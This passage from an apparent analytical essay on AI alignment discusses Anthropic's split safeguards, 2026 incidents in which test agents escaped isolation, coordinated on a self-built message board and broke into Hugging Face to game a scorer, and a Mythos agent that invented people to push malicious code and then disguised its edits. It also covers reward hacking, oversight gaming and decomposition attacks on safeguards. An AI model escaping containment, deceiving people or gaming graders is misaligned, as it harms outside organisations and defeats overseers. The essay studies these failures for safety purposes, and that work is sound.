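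These results count against the strong reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. The original GPT-4o and the retrained version answered the same questions under the same conditions, and only their weights differed. The retrained version did worse on all six benchmarks, so we can call it less safe across them without first choosing a context. This is the same dominance relation that answered Kelly's objection to "smarter than humans". It supports a comparison between the two models but doesn't show that either is safe.

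The evidence is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the misalignment is broad but varies between test questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports weak effects or none in some open models, and cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B trained on insecure code. The paper also finds that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), but warns that they may just be more sensitive to any further training.

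Zhang and colleagues did find signs of a common cause inside the network. They measured how narrow training shifted a model's internal activity, and the shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on unrelated test prompts. A model's internal activity on a question before the training also partly predicted its score on that question afterward. These results suggest that the damage is in the model, although context affects how much of it shows.

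### One model under two names

Anthropic's latest releases show how a developer divides the work in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released one model under two names in June 2026, with different safeguards for each. It did so again on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards against dangerous uses of biology and computer security. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

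The computer security safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to hacking, and a separate AI model then determines whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

This arrangement is close to the one the hidden-context argument supports. Vetting gives Anthropic information about the user that requests don't contain. When Anthropic knows nothing about the user, it relies on features of the request that tend to go with good or bad purposes. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but the safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only those. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for searching compiled programs.

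Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that judging requests without their context would produce errors of both kinds, and it has. Wrongly blocked requests show up in the results of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test on which GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat Fable 5.1. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent, about five points more than Fable. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its safeguards intervened, and paddo points out that the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not hacking. Mythos also outscored Astra, so whether Anthropic's model beats OpenAI's on this test depends on the safeguards around it.

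Errors of the other kind are rarer. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known vulnerabilities, and never succeeded with Fable alone. In ten sessions, the testers divided the job into requests that were each defensive or educational, and so within Anthropic's rules. As in the phishing email example, they didn't show the model the target or the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, each time because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. If so, Fable adds little marginal risk, which is the measure Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

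Even written instructions make a difference. Anthropic tested the model on clearly harmful requests, first with no instructions and then with the standing instructions it uses on its public website, leaving out its other safeguards both times. Harmless responses rose from 94.67 per cent to 99.53 per cent, so failures became about eleven times rarer. Refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects also rose, from zero to 0.34 per cent. The improvement fits the essay's thesis well, but training had already made the model respond harmlessly to about 19 in 20 harmful requests without any instructions.

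How strict the safeguards should be also depends on what the model can do. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that bioterrorists could find the information they needed on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Anthropic now judges that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In computer security, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's abilities had grown, and accepted that this would block some benign requests. A more capable model raises c in the earlier example.

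Anthropic handles most misuse with vetting and filters, but it treats the model's own conduct differently. It runs most of its alignment tests on Mythos 5.1 itself rather than on particular products. It found that some computer-use exercises in training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company corrected the problem by removing the faulty exercises from later training runs.

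The two halves of the work still affect each other. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards scores as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because Opus 4.8 answers some requests that Mythos would have refused. The security firm Gray Swan found a larger effect when it tested whether an automated attacker could hijack the model by hiding instructions in material the model reads while coding. The safeguards passed about 64 per cent of Fable's requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through those. None succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable answered directly. The safeguards may have passed on the more dangerous requests, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, Anthropic could not have found this weakness by testing Mythos alone, or by checking only that the safeguards caught suspicious requests.

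## The agent incidents of 2026: whether the fault lay in the model or its surroundings

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while taking tests of their hacking skills. No malicious user had told them to, so the hidden-context argument, which concerns misuse, doesn't cover these cases. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and some of the tests were faulty. The incidents support the claim that alignment is a property of deployments rather than models if those conditions fully explain the attacks, but count against it if different models behaved differently under the same conditions.

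### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw to exploit. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they got past this isolation on 8 July, found login details that other people had left exposed online, and used them to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

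METR counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that they had improvised on an internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate a passing answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI was not running any such check, and METR believes that the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

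So the agents had the rules right, even though they were wrong about the scorer. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and the agent that called the attack out of scope knew it was exceeding its task.

### Three causes in the reports

OpenAI puts the incident down to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate, according to METR, that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible by the intended route, so an agent given one of these can score only by cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. A month later, responders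 to a security alert found agents using a board during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

The models' tendencies came from training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the incident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program by comparing its own version's outputs with those of a hidden original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but its interface could not set the time, so it gave itself administrator's rights on the machine and changed the post. Training also rewarded cases like this, which can make a model more likely to do similar things later. The models also rarely gave up on a task, a quality that OpenAI generally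 wants. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's account alone.

Communication between agents made the problem much larger. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to channels of their own. On the board, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to risk their own scores in experiments that would help the rest. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

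When there are many agents, an idea that very few of them would have can still spread to the rest. If one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 30,000 agents will start one, and the others only have to find it and join. METR puts the number of agents that OpenAI launched in the tens of thousands. Someone who tested a few agents separately would almost certainly miss this behaviour.

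It's hard to say whether communication belongs with the model or with its surroundings. The messages on the board were part of each agent's surroundings, but most of them came from copies of the same model.

One episode resembles an experiment in changing the agents' surroundings. On 6 July, after agents had overloaded the internal service they were using as a message board, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of it, which erased the old messages, and blocked the flaws it had identified. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. OpenAI had left the impossible tasks and the shared service in place, so conditions still encouraged agents to build a message board. But the internal model had also gone through training while the earlier board was in use, and it may have learned during that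 training that such boards were useful.

### Accidents of configuration

Some of the summer's other incidents look more like accidents. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which models had to attack a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access, and the target happened to share its name with a real website. Like the assistant that bought the wrong fruit, a model acted on wrong information and attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

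Anthropic also pointed to misconfigured evaluations when it disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three real organisations in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real computer, but not why it would carry on after realising the computer was real, if it did realise.

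The fault lay in the setup if a model that respected every limit it knew about would have done the same thing. Such a model probably would have in Irregular's test, but it would not have at Hugging Face, however badly OpenAI had designed the test.

### Different models in the same test

The Hugging Face incident allows only a rough comparison between models. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the internal model and 5 per cent were copies of Sol, but one can infer little about their tendencies from these shares without knowing how many of each OpenAI launched. A more useful comparison includes only agents that came across the board, of which METR's search found 1,074 runs of the internal model and 122 of Sol. If 5 per cent of the 700 attackers were Sol, about 35 of its 122 agents took part, or 29 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for the internal model. These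 estimates use rounded figures, and some agents had much more time than others.

A better comparison comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

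| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had never told it to deceive anyone. AISI has mixed evidence about when the agent understood that its actions were real.

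Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 per cent of its runs and Sol in 3 per cent. If the ten bad runs had fallen at random among the two models' 78 runs, the chance of Sol having at most one would have been less than 2 per cent. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Sol's single bad run involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Differences in ability could also explain part of the gap, especially for the five other models, since a model that can't mount such an attack will have a clean record whatever its aims.

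Conditions also differed slightly between runs. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI doubts that this fully explains the misbehavior, because an agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need such instructions.

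The programmer Simon Willison (2026) instead described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" while the models' safety filters were off. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, because AISI chose the conditions and the models can't be held accountable. But it doesn't explain why nine of the ten bad runs came from one of the seven models.

AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in a simulation more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that, with OpenAI's filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, and Sol in 6.3 per cent.

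OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, contrasts the outside results with OpenAI's figures for how often each model went beyond its authorised target.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
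| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work, such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls. The two rows of the table don't contradict each other, because they measure different behaviour. Neither model dominates the other, in the sense used for comparing abilities, so whether Astra is better aligned than Sol can't be answered until someone specifies which conduct matters and where.

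A rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI describes "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on this in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. A good result may then reflect the test conditions more than how the model will behave elsewhere.

AISI found smaller differences between models in ordinary cheating. The Decoder reports that all five models in another set of AISI's hacking tests tried to get around the rules, at rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, had the lowest rate, and Sol's was 12.6 per cent. The July runs are therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's models are generally less obedient than OpenAI's.

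### The same model under different conditions

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks computer systems outside its task. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the product setup reduced the rate of such attacks, in the best case by a factor of more than 100.

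This is the strongest evidence for the surroundings, but it has several weaknesses. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the wording "can drop" suggests that the figure doesn't hold in every case. The instructions and the software changed together, so one can't tell which caused the drop. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. METR reports that OpenAI deactivated the internal research model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it, so the result may well come from a different model.

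The result also depends on the model, because an instruction to stay within bounds helps only if the model tends to follow it. ExploitGym's instructions had set a clear limit, and hundreds of agents worked hard to get around it. Better instructions may have worked because OpenAI had trained its models to obey that kind of instruction, in which case their success was partly due to training. A filter that blocks an action, however, works whether or not the model follows instructions. OpenAI has an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI ran it on records of the Hugging Face attack, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

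Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Some of this difference is probably due to time, because an agent that solves its task quickly can stop before it finds the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to take part. Even so, many agents that behaved acceptably on a possible task would probably have joined in if OpenAI had given them an impossible one.

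### Why the blame cannot be divided

Changing the model made a large difference, and so did changing the surroundings, but there may be no answer to how much of the blame each deserves. Suppose testers try two models in each of two settings and count the attacks per 1,000 runs.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0 | 1 |
| Reckless model | 1 | 30 |

A company that moves from the cautious model in the strict setting to the reckless model in the loose one goes from no attacks to 30. Whichever change it makes first adds one attack, and the second adds 29. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other. The setting is thus to blame for either 1 or 29 of the 30 attacks, depending on which change comes first, and dividing the blame equally would be a convention.

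More specific questions, such as how many attacks a given change would prevent, still have exact answers. Replacing the reckless model in the loose setting would prevent 29 of 30 attacks, and so would tightening the setting. So Narayanan and Kapoor can be right that known controls would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and someone else can also be right that a better-aligned model would not have attempted it. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report.

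The example also treats the model and the setting as separate things that can be swapped independently, but earlier settings had helped to produce the model. Faulty training exercises in the spring rewarded agents for getting past obstacles, and a model that OpenAI tested in July had learned to do this from them. Repairing a training exercise therefore changes the surroundings of the model being trained and also affects the character of the next model.

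None of this makes alignment purely a property of deployments. A tendency to cheat when a task is impossible can belong to a model even if it shows only under those conditions, just as solubility in water is a property of sugar even though sugar doesn't dissolve in oil. But one can't summarise all of a model's tendencies in a verdict such as "aligned" without naming the conditions.

No list of the conditions a system might face will ever be complete, either. Großmann cites a proof that no finite set of observations can in general certify that a system is aligned when there is no limit to the inputs it might receive. This rules out a general certificate based on testing alone, but not thorough testing within a restricted operating domain. The agents at Hugging Face, however, left the conditions that OpenAI had planned for. A safety argument based on restricted conditions has to show that the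 system will stay within them, which depends on how strong the barriers are and how hard the model tries to get past them.

### What developers and testers changed

OpenAI's plan after the incident covers both the model and its surroundings. OpenAI is strengthening the security of its research systems, monitoring more of its models' reasoning, changing how it trains and audits models for alignment, and centralising its response to incidents. For Astra, OpenAI says its safeguards have to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model.

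AISI mainly changed its tests. It is restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In its report, AISI advises that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. AISI had detected the July activity only afterwards, through general security monitoring, and it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

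OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Better filters around the product might have made a release safe enough, but OpenAI evidently did not want to rely on them. Cancelling a release protects the public from a model but does less to prevent harm from tests inside the company. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

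## One person's values: what behaviour cannot reveal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could detect that they were exceeding their task because someone had written down its limits. People rarely write down what they want from life, so researchers have looked for ways for a machine to infer it from their behaviour. Even one person's values are hard to turn into a target, although critics who think human values are too varied to provide one usually have disagreement between people in mind. Some of the best arguments for the single-person difficulty come from alignment researchers.

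### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in its modern form in 2000. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as starting with an environment and a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and looking for a reward function that makes the policy optimal.

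A person's behaviour always fits more than one reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other kinds matter more, but further observation can reduce them. A woman who walks to work through a park may like the park, or she may just be taking the shortest route. If roadworks make the park the longer route and she still walks through it, she isn't just taking the shortest one.

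*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no sequence of such experiments can rule out the unhelpful answer that her reward is zero everywhere. If it is, nothing she does is better or worse than anything else, so whatever she does is optimal.

The problem therefore fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition, and researchers have mostly responded as Tikhonov did. They commonly add assumptions until only one reward function is left, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Some choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out a reward that is zero everywhere. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) more cautiously estimate the whole set of rewards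 that fit the behaviour.

Researchers also have to allow for people's mistakes. They often assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's value to the person and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. RLHF uses a version of this rule. Suppose β is 1 and a woman on a diet has cake for lunch instead of salad on nine days out of ten. The rule then implies that cake is worth about 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 9) more to her than salad. But if she has a weakness for cake and regrets it each time, her mistakes all favour cake, and more data will only narrow the machine's estimate around the wrong value.

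### The dieter's mirror image

A machine that tried to infer her weaknesses along with her values could not separate the two from her behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases and turns R into a policy, p(R). They also assume that the machine already knows her policy perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn from watching her.

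Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the dieter eats the cake every day. Count salad as worth 0. At least five explanations fit.

| Explanation | What cake is worth to her | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | +1 | Takes the best option | Serve cake |
| Mirror image of the cake lover | −1 | Takes the worst option | Keep cake away |
| Impulsive dieter | +2 now and −5 later, so −3 | Takes the best option, but counts later effects at only 30 per cent | Keep cake away |
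| Mirror image of the dieter | −2 now and +5 later, so +3 | Takes the worst option, also counting later effects at 30 per cent | Serve cake |
| Creature of habit | 0 | Eats cake whatever it is worth | Nothing makes any difference |

The impulsive dieter eats the cake because it seems worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when she chooses. To learn more, one could ask her to order tomorrow's lunch today. All the effects then lie in the future, so the cake seems worth 0.3 × (2 − 5) = −0.9, and she orders salad. This is evidence against her being the cake lover, who would have ordered cake on either day. However, the dieter's mirror image also orders salad, because she sees the cake as worth +0.9 and picks the option that seems worst to her.

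No further test will distinguish the dieter from her mirror image. For any planner p, one can define a planner −p that treats every reward function R as p would treat −R. The two reversals cancel, so −p with −R produces exactly the same policy as p with R. Asking her doesn't help either, because what she says is also behaviour. A sincere dieter would say "I wish I hadn't eaten that", and so would a mirror image who reliably chose the worst way to get what she wants.

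Any reward function fits the behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it, like the creature of habit. If a machine assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function will make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists who face many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and their argument against it has three steps:

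1. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program, so the dieter and her mirror image are about equally simple.
2. Any planner and reward that fit must between them contain enough information to reproduce everything she does. "She does all this, and wants nothing" contains that and very little else, so it is close to the shortest explanation possible.
3. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to say exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would need a great many such details.

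The first two steps are proofs, given a reasonable programming language. (As with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, one can rig the language to favour any answer.) The third is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. But much of their conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the reasonable explanation were the shortest way to reproduce her behaviour, one could take the same program, relabel its output as a habit and set the reward to zero, adding only a few characters. A preference for simpler explanations could then favour the reasonable one only slightly.

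### Adding assumptions about people

People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what counts as roughly rational and which aims are likely. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have derived them from observation alone. They see their result as a reason to build such assumptions into machines.

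How much the result undermines the alignment problem depends on which assumptions are needed to make the problem well-posed again. Almost everyone will accept that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, and this assumption rules out both mirror images. People are less likely to agree on whether eating the cake is a lapse or a considered pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that one person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

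*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed assumption, resource rationality. The machine would assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a habit, for example, is a way to save the effort of planning. This would rule out a planner that aims for the worst, and it gives more weight to choices made after longer thought, such as a lunch order placed the day before. It therefore favours the dieter over the cake lover, but only by giving the choices she makes on reflection more authority than those she makes at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of the idea and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

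Another possibility is to examine the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money, and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, and judge from his confident play that he will win and be flattered. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, and calling is consistent with both. An observer who could see whether her reasoning uses the cards or Bob's manner could tell which she wants. But the observer would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards, and her behaviour doesn't settle that either.

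Language models may offer a shortcut. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that models trained to imitate human writing seem to learn roughly what words such as "helpful" and "honest" mean, and can often use them appropriately. That writing reflects people's shared assumptions about each other, so a model that imitates it will probably describe the dieter as someone who wants to lose weight and is struggling. This fixes the failure that Armstrong and Mindermann found about as well as human judgement does, and it inherits the variation in human judgement. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that language models were reliable enough to serve as models of people by themselves, though newer models may give less reason for doubt. Better models would not refute the main point of Mitchell's critics, that a system can know what people want without trying to provide it.

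### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the machine's role from observer to partner. A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. The paper describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which both players receive the human's reward but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it.

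In their example, a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes many more. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot learns that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would give the wrong answer here, because it assumes that she is only maximising the value of what she makes herself.

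Uncertainty about the reward can also make a robot accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can either act at once or let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 6 points or minus 4 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average. If the robot waits and she switches it off only when the plan is bad, the average rises to 3. A robot that was sure of the plan's value would gain nothing by waiting.

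The robot's incentive to wait depends on her judgement. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. A robot that thought the mirror image equally plausible, with her as likely to choose the worst option as the best, would put e at 0.5 and ignore her. Assistance games therefore prevent a machine from committing too early to a mistaken reward, but they don't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the machine can learn from the human only if it already has a roughly correct idea of how her actions relate to her wishes.

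Assistance games are also hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used small grid worlds with at most about ten possible reward parameters, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning as intractable while a robot is running. For one version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best possible reward, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Such a limit doesn't make the problem ill-defined, just as squaring the circle with compass and straightedge is a well-defined problem even though it has been proved impossible.

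A more basic limitation is that the game's definition assumes that the human knows her own reward function and that it never changes.

### Preferences that the machine can change

Suppose Alice, for her health, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later one. The question is harder if the assistant itself changed her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be content with a result that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

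Their simplest model is about Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material once. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but after converting he would score it at +100. If each showing is scored by the values Bob has at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans two steps ahead therefore has no reason to convert him, but one that plans three ahead does.

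Carroll and colleagues use Bob and several other examples to compare eight notions of alignment for such cases. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants more than anything to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob, because he will enjoy it later |
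| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the person approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The people he might have become without the AI | Gives up on helping him to improve on that course, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how his preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
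| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later effects | Serves clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead him away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | May permit only doing nothing, as with Bob |

Several of these are already in use, at least approximately. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the first. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard form of RLHF to the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward the model for flattering them or hiding information. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that current systems can shift opinions, at least for a while.

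Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which applies dominance to the different versions of one person. If every version of Bob prefers a policy to inaction, that policy is an improvement whichever version has authority, but dominance gives no guidance where the versions disagree.

The mathematics can't settle such disagreements. If Bob were a child who hated piano lessons and would later love them, the numbers could be the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the machine knows what each version of a person prefers and how its own actions would change those preferences. Their problem therefore remains even if someone solves Armstrong and Mindermann's. An assistance game doesn't solve it either, because the difficulty is no longer the machine's uncertainty about a fact. Großmann extends the worry to societies, where widespread contact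 with AI might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency, and so change the standard by which they judge it.

Parents, teachers and doctors routinely help people whose preferences change, without a theory of which self should count. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive notion of the *optimal* policy in these cases, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could make *acceptable* trade-offs. Acceptability is a weaker standard than Hadamard's, since many policies could meet it. Designers would still have to choose between an assistant that does very little and one that acts on contestable judgements about good and bad influence.

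### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble comes partly from treating preferences as basic. Formally, a preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking, and a machine needs that reason to predict what that person would want in a new situation. If the dieter chooses salad because she wants to be healthy, she may also want to know about a swimming class, but she probably won't if she chooses it because it is cheap.

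The reasons usually involve richer concepts, such as health, honesty or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each concept separately, weighs the results against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

Sometimes she can't complete the second stage. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither, and yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country should decide the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A machine that maximises a reward function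 may therefore steer her towards a country, or a career, before she has formed any view of which is better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work well for a system confined to one task, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort. A single reward function works badly for a general assistant that helps someone for years. Even if the assistant had a separate reward function for each task, adding up the rewards across tasks would give it an incentive to manipulate that person into asking for whatever is easiest to satisfy.

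They propose that AI systems should instead meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant might remind the dieter of what she asked for, let her change her mind, and avoid talking her out of her worries to make its job easier. It could do this without knowing whether she is really a cake lover. The standard can still give guidance when a person's preferences are incomplete or conflict over time. But it also means that her wishes no longer fully determine what her assistant should do. Someone else has to help decide what a good assistant is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the matter to negotiate it.

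## Many people's values: the voting problem inside preference training

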